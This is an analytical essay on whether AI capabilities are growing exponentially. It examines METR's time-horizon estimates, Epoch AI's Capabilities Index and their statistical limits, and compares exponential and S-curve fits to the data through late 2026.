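METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and was fairly confident that the true figure was above 5.3 hours. Starting from GPT-4's 3.6 minutes in November 2023, the horizon would have reached about 50 minutes by February 2026 if it had doubled every seven months, 4.6 hours if it had doubled every 131 days, and about 11 hours if it had doubled every 3.6 months. The seven-month trend, which many people still quote, is therefore much too slow for the period since the summit. The 131-day trend is also a little slow, partly because METR fitted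 it to a period that includes the flat year after GPT-4's launch.

A model that can finish tasks a thousand times longer than an earlier model could is not necessarily a thousand times more capable.

### Other kinds of work

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so its horizons can't be applied directly to law, accounting or design. In 2025, METR compared trends across nine benchmarks to see whether software was unusual. It found similar exponential growth in other domains but very different horizons, and it expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

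A gap of that kind means the field reaches a given horizon later than software does. Suppose models' horizon in some field is a hundredth of their horizon in software, and both double every four months. A factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings, so the field trails software by a little over two years. If the field's horizon doubles only once a year, the gap widens.

Two other sets of programming tasks give some idea of how much the results depend on the test. On the 500 screened tasks from SWE-bench, METR found an exponential trend with a shorter doubling time than on its own tasks, which it attributed to how people had estimated the SWE-bench tasks' length. On WeirdML, a collection of unusual machine-learning problems, horizons doubled about every five months but in early 2026 were almost four times as long as METR's.

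In some fields the method doesn't work, because the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to whether a model can do it. Nguyen and Fithian mention that METR found little correlation between human time and model success on questions about videos, and that Mertens and colleagues found little across a broad range of tasks from the labour market. A weak correlation means a small β in the formula, which produces absurd results. If β were 0.1 instead of 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of five hours would have an 80% horizon of about one second. Models may still be improving quickly in such fields, but a time horizon is the wrong way to measure it.

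A critic of METR's chart, in a reply published by Transformer, doubts that the other benchmarks add much support even where the method works, because annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are often as artificial as METR's, and AI companies train their models heavily for all of them. This is a good reason not to count the nine benchmarks as independent confirmations. But guesswork alone would not create a trend. If every guess were double the true time, all the horizons would double and the rate of growth would stay the same. Training for the benchmarks is a more serious problem, because it could make models improve faster on all the tests than they do elsewhere.

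### Too few long tasks

The larger version of METR's test has 228 tasks, ranging from a few seconds' work to more than a day's. Only 31 of them take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and used estimates for the rest. No task takes longer than 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* found no measured time above 18.5 hours in its sample of the data.

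This did little harm while models failed at most long tasks, but by February 2026 they no longer did. Cotra, who works at METR, says the test has 19 software tasks that should take a person more than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR needs many tasks that a model fails in order to locate the length at which it fails half the time, and it was running out of such tasks. The top of Opus 4.6's confidence interval, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of the longest task in the test, so it reflects the shape of the fitted curve more than anything METR observed.

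Small choices in the analysis also matter more when there are few long tasks. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a technique that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to about 12. The choice of tasks has a larger effect. METR says it often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

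The 80% horizons are even less reliable. METR fits only two numbers for each model, the horizon and the slope, so one curve has to describe both easy and hard tasks. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) explains that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very long tasks. The new successes flatten the curve, and a flatter curve drops below 80% at a shorter task length. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) argues that the published 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. Moss also found that four different growth curves fit the 50% horizons about equally well and diverge only in the future.

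Commenters on the blog post *How to game the METR plot* disagreed about whether data this thin could support any conclusions. One pointed out that METR's original interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to over 20 hours. Another replied that many different curves relating success to task length lead to the same exponential trend. Both are right, since each model's horizon can be very uncertain while the trend is fairly clear across many models whose horizons span a several-hundredfold range.

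METR's remedy is to write more and longer tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged the need, since most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. The tasks added in January cut the upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But longer tasks make it harder to measure human performance for comparison. Paying four engineers to spend 60 hours each on one task would cost at least $12,000 at METR's rates, before any bonuses, and some would probably fail.

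Cotra also points to some evidence from outside the test. AI agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, and converted a large game to run on another system. Each job would take a person weeks or months. The results had flaws, but they were better than one would expect from a literal reading of the agents' horizons. The jobs had exceptionally clear specifications, which probably explains much of the difference.

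### Uncertain human times

METR's figures for how long humans take on each task have two opposing biases. They leave out people who failed, which makes tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed longest are the most likely to give up. But the people METR hires have never seen the project before, so METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert familiar with the project would need. For 29% of the tasks, METR used an expert's estimate instead of a measured time, because too few people succeeded or it had no usable attempts.

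The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much this matters in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR treats each human time as exact, whereas ErnestScribbler recalculated the results to allow for the small number of attempts, the failures and the tasks that nobody finished. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

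The doubling time is much more robust than the horizons themselves because it depends only on their ratios. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, so are all the horizons, and the line on a logarithmic chart moves up without changing its slope. Forecasts based on the chart are robust for the same reason. If every horizon were ten times too long, a forecaster would have to push back the date for any given task length by 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the current rate.

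An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. For example, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR used stronger people for harder tasks. Those people would have finished sooner than typical professionals, so METR would have underestimated both the length of the long tasks and the rate of growth. Experts who overestimate how long big projects take would cause the opposite error. If they doubled the length of the longest tasks while METR's short tasks were accurate, Opus 4.6's horizon would be six hours, and the doubling time since November 2023 would be 4.1 months instead of 3.5. If the horizon were three hours, the doubling time would be 4.8 months. The doubling time would match the old seven-month trend only if the long tasks alone were overestimated about fourteenfold.

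### Unrealistic tasks

METR chooses tasks that need no background knowledge of a particular project and that a computer can score, but most jobs involve other people, partly stated goals and results that no program can grade. METR agrees with its critics that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who knew the project well might need much less time.

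In the original paper, METR rated its tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" that might distinguish real work from its tests, and found that models did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, it found that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the overall quality of their work instead of scoring it automatically. METR defends its result by pointing to similar, though noisier, trends in various subsets of its tasks. Those trends support the growth rate for well-specified software work but don't show how long a real job a model can handle. Critics such as Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argue that METR's chart greatly exaggerates that length.

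### Is every doubling the same size?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and used METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty rises with task length. They fitted a spline, a flexible curve that could take any shape as long as longer tasks never became easier on average.

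Difficulty rose steadily with task length over most of the range but was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a model that could do the two-minute tasks could do many of the half-hour ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the spline was just fitting noise by testing how well it predicted results on groups of tasks they had held back. It did better than METR's straight line on all 12 of their measures, mostly because it was more accurate for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

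This matters for the period since the summit because GPT-4 was at the bottom of the flat stretch in November 2023. About three of the seven and a half doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took place below 30 minutes, where doublings came easily. But growth didn't slow once models passed 30 minutes, as it should have if those easy doublings were the source of the rapid growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of an hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours just under a year later, so the horizon doubled about every three months. Even if Opus 4.6's horizon was only 5.3 hours, the low end of its interval, the doubling time over that year was under five months.

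Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart. Their model also gives each AI an ability score based on its results across all the tasks. After rescaling, these scores matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). Their own horizons, which account for the flat stretch, matched less well. METR's chart may be a good record of how models' ability at software tasks has grown, even where the minutes it gives for a model are wrong.

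Nguyen and Fithian had no data on tasks longer than 30 hours. Beyond that length, difficulty may keep rising steadily, as it does between half an hour and a day, or it may level off again for a stretch or rise steeply. Horizons could jump from days to weeks with little improvement in the models if difficulty levels off, or stall while the models continue to improve if it rises steeply.

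## Can any index of AI ability show exponential growth?

METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks. Epoch AI measures ability more broadly by combining results from 41 benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score on the index has risen in roughly a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year, while time horizons have grown about tenfold a year. Both trends can be right, because when a quantity grows exponentially, its logarithm rises in a straight line. Whether progress looks linear or exponential therefore depends on the measure, and ability has no agreed unit that would show which measure is closer to the truth.

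### From test scores to ability

Because benchmarks saturate, few can compare the models of 2023 with those of 2026. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by linking benchmarks through models that have taken several of them. Epoch AI compares the ECI to chess Elo ratings, with benchmarks as the models' opponents. Elo ratings can rank two players who have never met by using their games against others.

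Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as ability increases. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Inverting the formula converts a score into an ability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), an essay critical of all such scales, gives an example with a slope of 1. A model that scores 88% has odds of 88 to 12, or 7.3. The natural logarithm of 7.3 is 2, so the model's ability is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty. A model that scores 27% has odds of 27 to 73, or 0.37, whose logarithm is −1, so its ability is 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty and 3 units below the first model's ability.

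The gap between two models on the index is the difference in the log-odds of their benchmark scores, divided by the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI estimates a slope of 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML, two benchmarks of about equal difficulty. Scores of 88% and 27% would therefore put two models 14 points apart on the index if they came from ARC-AGI and 37 points apart if they came from WeirdML.

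Epoch AI estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, finding the values that best fit all the scores. Suppose models A and B took an old test, and models B and C took a new one. B's two results show how much harder the new test is, which makes it possible to compare A with C. The calculation gives a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch AI publishes the average and a 90% interval. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, since scores near the extremes reveal little. The method doesn't use release dates or computing power, so it doesn't assume any trend over time.

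The estimates are least reliable for the hardest tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method and warns that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, funded the paper, and members of its safety team helped write it, but the index belongs to Epoch AI.

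The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. The predicted scores would stay the same if every ability and difficulty increased by 100, or if they all doubled and the slopes halved. Epoch AI therefore has to choose a scale, and it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lewis notes that GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier scale. Epoch AI calls the scale arbitrary and says it has no maximum, so the index, unlike a benchmark score, doesn't have to flatten as models improve.

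### Fourteen points a year

These are some of the models that set records, with the scores that Epoch AI gave them in September 2026:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
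| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The first two rows show the flat year after GPT-4's launch, which also appears in METR's data. Epoch AI draws separate lines for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in text before answering, and for other models. Record-setting reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024. Other models gained 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025.

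Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newest model had joined Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. The trend line that Epoch AI had fitted to records up to June projected a score of 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of that trend and just below the top of the range.

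One model at the edge of its range is weak evidence that progress has sped up again, and the comparison is slightly unfair because the scores change over time. Jaeho Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but by November Epoch AI had it at 169, probably because Epoch AI re-estimates the index as it adds results. If the newest models' scores have all risen by a few points, Fable 5.2's lead over the old trend line is smaller than it looks.

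The evidence for a speed-up in 2024 is stronger. In its first analysis of the question, Epoch AI found that the pace nearly doubled around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. That analysis used scores going back to December 2021, and Epoch AI warned that those from before 2023 were very uncertain. The earlier rate is 6 or 8 points a year, depending on the data and the dividing date, but either way it is about half the later rate.

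Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the finding more rigorously, using eight candidate curves that ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the following six months, then added the next AI model to the data and repeated the process. They did this for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index made only from mathematics tests and one made only from WeirdML.

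On the first three measures, two separate straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on one measure or another, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. WeirdML showed no speed-up. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained their models for such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that did speed up all rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and Epoch AI cautions that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

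### Why one line is straight and the other curves upwards

Suppose time horizons grow tenfold a year, the rate METR estimated in November 2026, while the index gains 14 points a year. Then 14 points go with a tenfold rise in the horizon, and each single point multiplies the horizon by the fourteenth root of 10:

10^(1/14) ≈ 1.18

The horizon therefore doubles about every 4.2 points. Under METR's slower January estimate, that the horizon doubles every 131 days, each point would multiply it by 1.15.

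One can check this against individual models. Starting from GPT-4's measured horizon of 3.5 minutes and adding 18% per point gives the following:

| Model | ECI | Predicted horizon | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 46 minutes | 1 hour |
| o3 | 147.1 | 1.8 hours | 2.0 hours |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.9 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 2.9 hours | 4.9 hours |
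| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 6.6 hours | about 12 hours |

The estimates for the two Opus models include METR's March 2026 correction. Every prediction is below METR's estimate but within its 95% interval. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because any two measures that rise over the same years will match to some extent. Still, it shows that the two charts are compatible.

METR's formula has the same form as Epoch AI's, but uses the logarithm of a model's horizon in place of ability and the logarithm of a task's length in place of difficulty. If METR had published the logarithms, its chart would be a nearly straight line too. Lewis found that the plain percentage of METR's tasks that a model completes follows much the same line. Each extra 6 percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

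The exponential still reflects more than how the results are presented. METR timed people on the tasks separately, and better models could have handled tasks only slightly longer than those earlier models managed. Lewis accepts that the relationship is a real finding.

### Equal steps and a true zero

On an *interval scale*, equal steps represent equal amounts. Going from 1°C to 2°C is the same increase in temperature as going from 30°C to 31°C. A *ratio scale* also has a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful. Celsius has no true zero, so 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. Length, money and temperature in kelvin are on ratio scales.

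A doubling time makes sense only on a ratio scale, and the ECI is not one. The index rose by 38% from GPT-4 (126) to Claude Fable 5.2 (174). If Epoch AI had fixed its two reference models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2 would have scored 26 and 74, and the index would have nearly tripled. The weaker claim that each year's gain is larger than the last by some constant factor needs only an interval scale, but that still requires every point on the scale to stand for the same amount of ability.

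Lewis, who wrote the essay in August 2026 as a contractor with the research organisation Forethought, argues that no existing measure of AI ability meets either requirement. On this view, "AI is improving exponentially" and "AI is hitting a wall" are both claims about quantities that nobody knows how to measure. An exact measure of something related to ability can still distort ability itself. Sprint times are exact, for example, but a footballer who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football.

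An index of AI ability can show exponential growth if it uses the odds of a right answer instead of their logarithm. Odds have a true zero, and doubling them has a clear meaning. A gain of 14 ECI points multiplies the odds about 19-fold on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, but only threefold on one with WeirdML's. Growth is exponential in both cases, but the rate depends on the benchmark, and nothing determines which benchmark is the right one.

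The problem would disappear if all benchmarks had the same slope. Psychologists call this the Rasch model, and the Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science* explains why one school of thought treats it as the only true measurement model. Under this model, a comparison between two test-takers comes out the same whichever questions they answer. Lewis thinks researchers might, with great effort, assemble AI benchmarks that fit the model. This would give them a sound scale for success at answering questions, but such success is not the same as ability. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics exercise and another gets 4, the first pupil's odds of answering correctly are 2.25 times the second's, but no teacher would conclude that the first is 2.25 times as good at mathematics.

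### The assumed curve

Epoch AI's equal steps come from the link function σ, which it assumed. Under σ, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark takes the same gain in ability as going from 73% to 88%. Other curves would space the models differently. If scores instead rose in a straight line with ability between 0% and 100%, going from 80% to 95% would take the same gain in ability as going from 50% to 65%, whereas under σ it takes 2.5 times as much.

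The data do not show which curve is right. Lewis notes that the *Rosetta Stone* paper tried both and found that they fitted almost equally well, explaining 86% and 87% of the variation in scores. Chess organisers replaced the bell curve in the original Elo system with the logistic curve because weaker players won more often than the bell curve predicted. AI benchmarks are too noisy near 0% and 100% for a similar test.

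Lewis concedes that this is a small problem by itself. Changing the curve would shift the gaps between neighbouring models, but the overall trend would look much the same. But Epoch AI also assumes that the same curve, shifted and stretched, fits every benchmark. In practice, the benchmarks' curves vary in how closely they resemble σ. If each benchmark can have its own curve shape, the scores determine only the order of the models, and the gaps between them could be almost any size.

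### Benchmarks built around current models

People write new benchmarks to tell today's best models apart, so the tests change as the models improve. Lewis imagines that AI progress is really slowing, while each new benchmark covers a narrower range of ability than the one before. Models would then master each test quickly, and an index could show steady progress in a straight line. If progress were accelerating and each new test covered a wider range, the index could also show a straight line.

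Epoch AI's method can in principle separate changes in models from changes in tests, since it estimates a slope for each benchmark. But it assumes that all benchmarks share one curve, and it has little data. A test of human ability may have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people. The ECI treats each benchmark as a single question, so it has only a few dozen questions and about 200 models, most of which have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks.

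Education researchers face a similar difficulty when they link exams for different school years to see how fast children progress. The same children can seem to speed up or slow down as they get older, depending on the method. Similarly, an early version of Epoch AI's own index made the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people had found the later step less impressive. The *Rosetta Stone* paper suggested that the scores for early models might be unreliable, or that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made a large change feel small. Lewis thinks the sizes of the steps were not meaningful enough to need explaining.

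### Could one flaw explain both speed-ups?

Lewis also suspects that the index may have sped up in 2024 partly because it began to measure what new models did best. Reasoning models arrived that year, along with many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where those models are strongest. Consistent with this, Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, on average.

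METR's test also combines two kinds of task. Its shortest tasks are single actions, such as choosing the right file, and most of the others are whole projects. A project requires many correct actions in a row, which magnifies small differences between models. A model that gets each action right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of completing a chain of 20, while one that gets each right 99% of the time has an 82% chance. Progress in METR's data sped up at about the point where models had mastered the single actions and moved on to the projects. If Lewis is right, the two speed-ups do not confirm each other, because both come from switching to tests that separate reasoning models more sharply.

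The explanation works better for the index than for time horizons. A sharper test does not in itself change the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It can mislead only by making METR's fitted curve match the data poorly. This does happen. Lewis reports that changing Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its estimated horizon by about a quarter, even though the model has done better. But that is less than half a doubling, and horizons grew about 200-fold over the period. Errors of that size could not make a seven-month doubling time look like a four-month one.

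The flat stretch Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks is a more serious distortion, but time horizons kept growing just as fast after models passed it.

WeirdML, the one measure built from a single benchmark, showed no speed-up. This fits Lewis's account, but it also fits Epoch AI's explanation that companies hadn't trained models for such restrictive conditions. A fixed test that covered 2023 to 2026 and lay outside mathematics and programming would help decide between them. Epoch AI says a shortage of benchmarks with a wide enough range limits its analysis. Lewis calls the case for a shared flaw far from conclusive, since the newer benchmarks might be sharper while the index still measures ability correctly.

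### What the order of models can establish

We can mostly be sure of the order of the models, even if the size of every gap between them is in doubt. Stretching or squeezing the scale cannot put GPT-4 above GPT-5. Lewis accepts this, and also that people can often tell a large gap from a small one without a proper unit. For example, most people would agree that the gap in how democratic North Korea and the United States are is larger than the gap between the United States and Iceland, though no one can say how many times larger.

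Half of Amodei's claim is about whether AI surpasses most people at most things, which depends only on who does better and would have the same answer on any scale. Extending a trend to a threshold doesn't require a scale with equal steps either. A straight line through ECI scores and the matching exponential curve through time horizons reach the corresponding thresholds on the same day. But a forecaster needs a reason to think the line will stay straight, and that reason can't come from the scale.

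The ranking of models is less clear when they have different strengths. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 on the general index, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored 170 on an index of mathematics tests but 164 on one of software engineering, where Fable 5.1 led with 167. Which model ranks higher overall depends on how many tests of each kind the general index includes. Comparing models with people is harder still, because skills that go together in people don't always go together in AI. Lewis compares this to how a bat would see humans, as having excellent eyesight but very poor sonar.

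### Time and money

Much of the criticism doesn't apply to time horizons, because they are measured in minutes, a real unit with a true zero. It therefore makes sense to say that the length of software tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate has grown exponentially, doubling every few months, and the evidence supports this. But it is a mistake to read this as a claim about ability in general.

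METR's corrected figures put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 293 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later, at 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to the horizon, Opus 4.6 would have added more ability than all the AI research before it. These two scores are uncertain, but the problem doesn't depend on them, because each doubling in any exponential trend adds as much as everything that came before. That is unremarkable for computing power or money, but few people would accept it for intelligence.

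Lewis suspects that the exponential has more to do with people than with AI. As a task gets harder for someone, the time they need seems to grow exponentially. Multiplication that takes an adult a second might take a child a minute, and a problem that a doctoral student in mathematics solves in an afternoon might take that adult weeks of study. Research on how long people take to answer test questions broadly supports this pattern. If it holds, steady gains in a model's ability will appear as exponential growth in its horizon.

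The length of a task therefore depends on who does it. METR found that its own engineers completed tasks taken from METR's code about ten times as fast as the people it hired. This difference hardly affects the growth rate, but it matters a good deal for any claim that a model has reached "a day's work" or "a month's work".

Money is the other real unit, and Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option. The price customers will pay for a better model shows how much they value the improvement, though not how much more able the model is. According to Lewis, AI companies' revenue and investment are growing roughly exponentially, while effects on employment remain hard to see. Factors such as subsidised prices distort revenue, which can also rise when more people adopt a model that hasn't changed.

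### Predicting without equal steps

IQ has no true zero, and its scale is fitted to a bell curve by convention, but it still predicts school results and job performance reasonably well. Early thermometers were useful long before physicists worked out what temperature was, even though mercury and alcohol expand at slightly different rates and so gave slightly different readings. Lewis hopes AI measurement might improve as temperature measurement did, through repeated correction between theory and instruments, but notes that thermometer readings differed by small amounts, whereas different measures of AI show trends of different shapes.

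The ECI should therefore be judged by what it predicts. It predicts results on other tests well, including METR's, where a model's ECI score gives a fair idea of its time horizon. It is worse at predicting performance on real work. Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. Naam compared time horizons estimated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI's work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the estimates were always too long by the same factor, the growth rate would still be correct, but Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolated trend.

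## Do the data fit an exponential better than an S-curve?

An exponential fits METR's time horizons better than the S-curve that three researchers fitted to them in February 2026. That curve levelled off at about three and a half hours, but METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month. An S-curve with a higher ceiling could still fit the data. A single exponential doesn't fit the whole record well either, because horizons have grown faster since 2024 than they did before.

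### Why the start of an S-curve looks exponential

Suppose time horizons follow a logistic curve with ceiling K, midpoint date m and initial growth rate r:

L(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Long before the midpoint, this is almost identical to the exponential E(t) = K × e^(r(t − m)). Dividing one by the other gives

L(t) / E(t) = 1 − L(t) / K

A logistic curve that has reached some fraction of its ceiling therefore lies exactly that fraction below the exponential it started on. It is 1% below the exponential when it reaches 1% of its ceiling, and 10% below when it reaches 10%.

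METR's uncertainty is far larger than that. Its 95% interval for o3 runs from 1.2 to 3.4 hours, around an estimate of 2.0. If o3 had been at a tenth of the ceiling, it would have fallen about 13 minutes short of the exponential. The gap reaches a factor of two, roughly METR's margin of error for a single model, only at the S-curve's midpoint, when one doubling remains. Having many models helps less than one might expect, because nobody knows what the original exponential was, and a slightly slower one can account for a small shortfall.

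### An S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the data support a coming plateau about as well as they support continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to METR's original estimates for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR's own paper had mentioned an S-curve and put its midpoint far in the future, but they found a midpoint of 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

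A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, so a midpoint of 6 June 2025 implies a low ceiling. METR estimated time horizons of 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A logistic curve with that midpoint that passes through both estimates levels off at about 208 minutes.

In Ge and colleagues' comparison, this S-curve typically missed METR's estimates by about 5 minutes, and METR's exponential missed them by about 18. Much of the difference comes from how they measured error. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a 10% miss counts equally for weak and strong models. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the minutes themselves and then scored both curves in minutes, which favours the S-curve and makes the result depend almost entirely on the last few models. For example, the 208-minute curve gives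 GPT-4 a horizon of a few seconds, while METR's estimate at the time was 5.4 minutes. That is a huge relative error, but it barely affects a score measured in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and that they tested each curve on the same data used to fit it.

Their other model offers a reason to expect a plateau. It treats a model's horizon h as the product of two abilities that improve separately:

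h = γ1 × b(t) × (1 + γ2 × r(t))

Here b is base ability, which comes from larger models and more data, and r is reasoning ability, which counts only for models trained to reason. Each follows its own S-curve, and γ1 and γ2 are constants. Because the abilities multiply, the total can look exponential throughout if one starts rising quickly as the other levels off. The fitted midpoint for base ability is 21 November 2024, ten weeks after the first reasoning model came out, and the one for reasoning is 6 June 2026. If this account is right, exponential growth will continue only if another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives in time. Ge and colleagues leave it to others to judge whether one will.

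They also prove a general result about a simplified version of the model that multiplies several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints. The product grows exponentially until the first midpoint, its growth rate falls each time another component matures, and it levels off after the last. This doesn't match recent history, since the growth rate of time horizons rose after 2024. The model they fitted to the data avoids this problem because the "1 +" in its formula allows growth to speed up when reasoning arrives.

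The preprint describes its aim as a "compelling alternative rather than a definitive rebuttal" and calls continued exponential growth plausible. A version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The preprint's title, which is a question, fits the analysis better than the later title's denial.

### How later models compared

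By the time the preprint appeared, METR had measured a model with a time horizon above the simple S-curve's ceiling. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a January podcast interview with a METR researcher, mentions a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. That estimate was very uncertain, with an interval starting below two hours, so it didn't refute the curve by itself.

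Claude Opus 4.6 was a harder test for the 208-minute curve, which predicts about 3.2 hours for February 2026. METR's newer set of tasks raised its estimates for recent models by up to 55%. Raising the prediction by 55% gives 4.9 hours, still just below METR's interval for Opus 4.6, which began at 5.3 hours.

METR's original exponential also badly underpredicted Opus 4.6. Extending its seven-month doubling time from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a time horizon of a little under four hours for the same month. Opus 4.6 was therefore evidence both against an early plateau and for growth faster than the original trend.

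The model with separate base and reasoning abilities is harder to test, because its forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026. In this model, improvements in reasoning after the June midpoint could at most double the time horizon again, and improvements in base ability could add less than another doubling. Epoch AI's index has since risen from 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, in June, to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, in November. About three points of that rise may come from re-estimating the scores. If the earlier relationship between the index and the time horizon still holds, the rest corresponds to about two doublings, which is already about the most possible under the model.

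Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post from May 2026, made the S-curve paper its leading example of a common mistake, which is to assume that an exponential will end just when somebody fits a curve to it. The post accepts that every exponential must end eventually. Forecasters, for example, kept predicting that annual solar installations would level off, but installations kept growing. For anyone who doesn't understand what drives a trend, the post recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. AI companies have been scaling up their models since about 2019, so the rule gives a median of seven more years and a 22% chance that the trend ends within two.

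The answer depends heavily on which trend one means. By May 2026, the faster growth that began in 2024 had lasted little more than two years, and under the same rule it has nearly an even chance of ending within the next two. The post's history of air-speed records also partly resembles the model the post criticises. Propellers, turbojets and later engines each improved and then reached their limits, and the record rose only while new kinds of engine kept arriving.

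An S-curve with a higher ceiling remains possible. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss found that four curves fitted about equally well, including one that levels off. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, replied that the data go back to 2019, and guessed that only an exponential or something slightly faster would fit the whole period well. Moss then added the earlier models, and the four curves still fitted about equally well, though all of them fitted poorly around a kink where growth sped up.

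### What the start date does to the fit

METR's fits give shorter doubling times the later they start: 197 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. If growth were exactly exponential, the doubling time would be about the same from any start date. An S-curve would give longer doubling times from later dates, and a superexponential curve would give shorter ones, as seen here.

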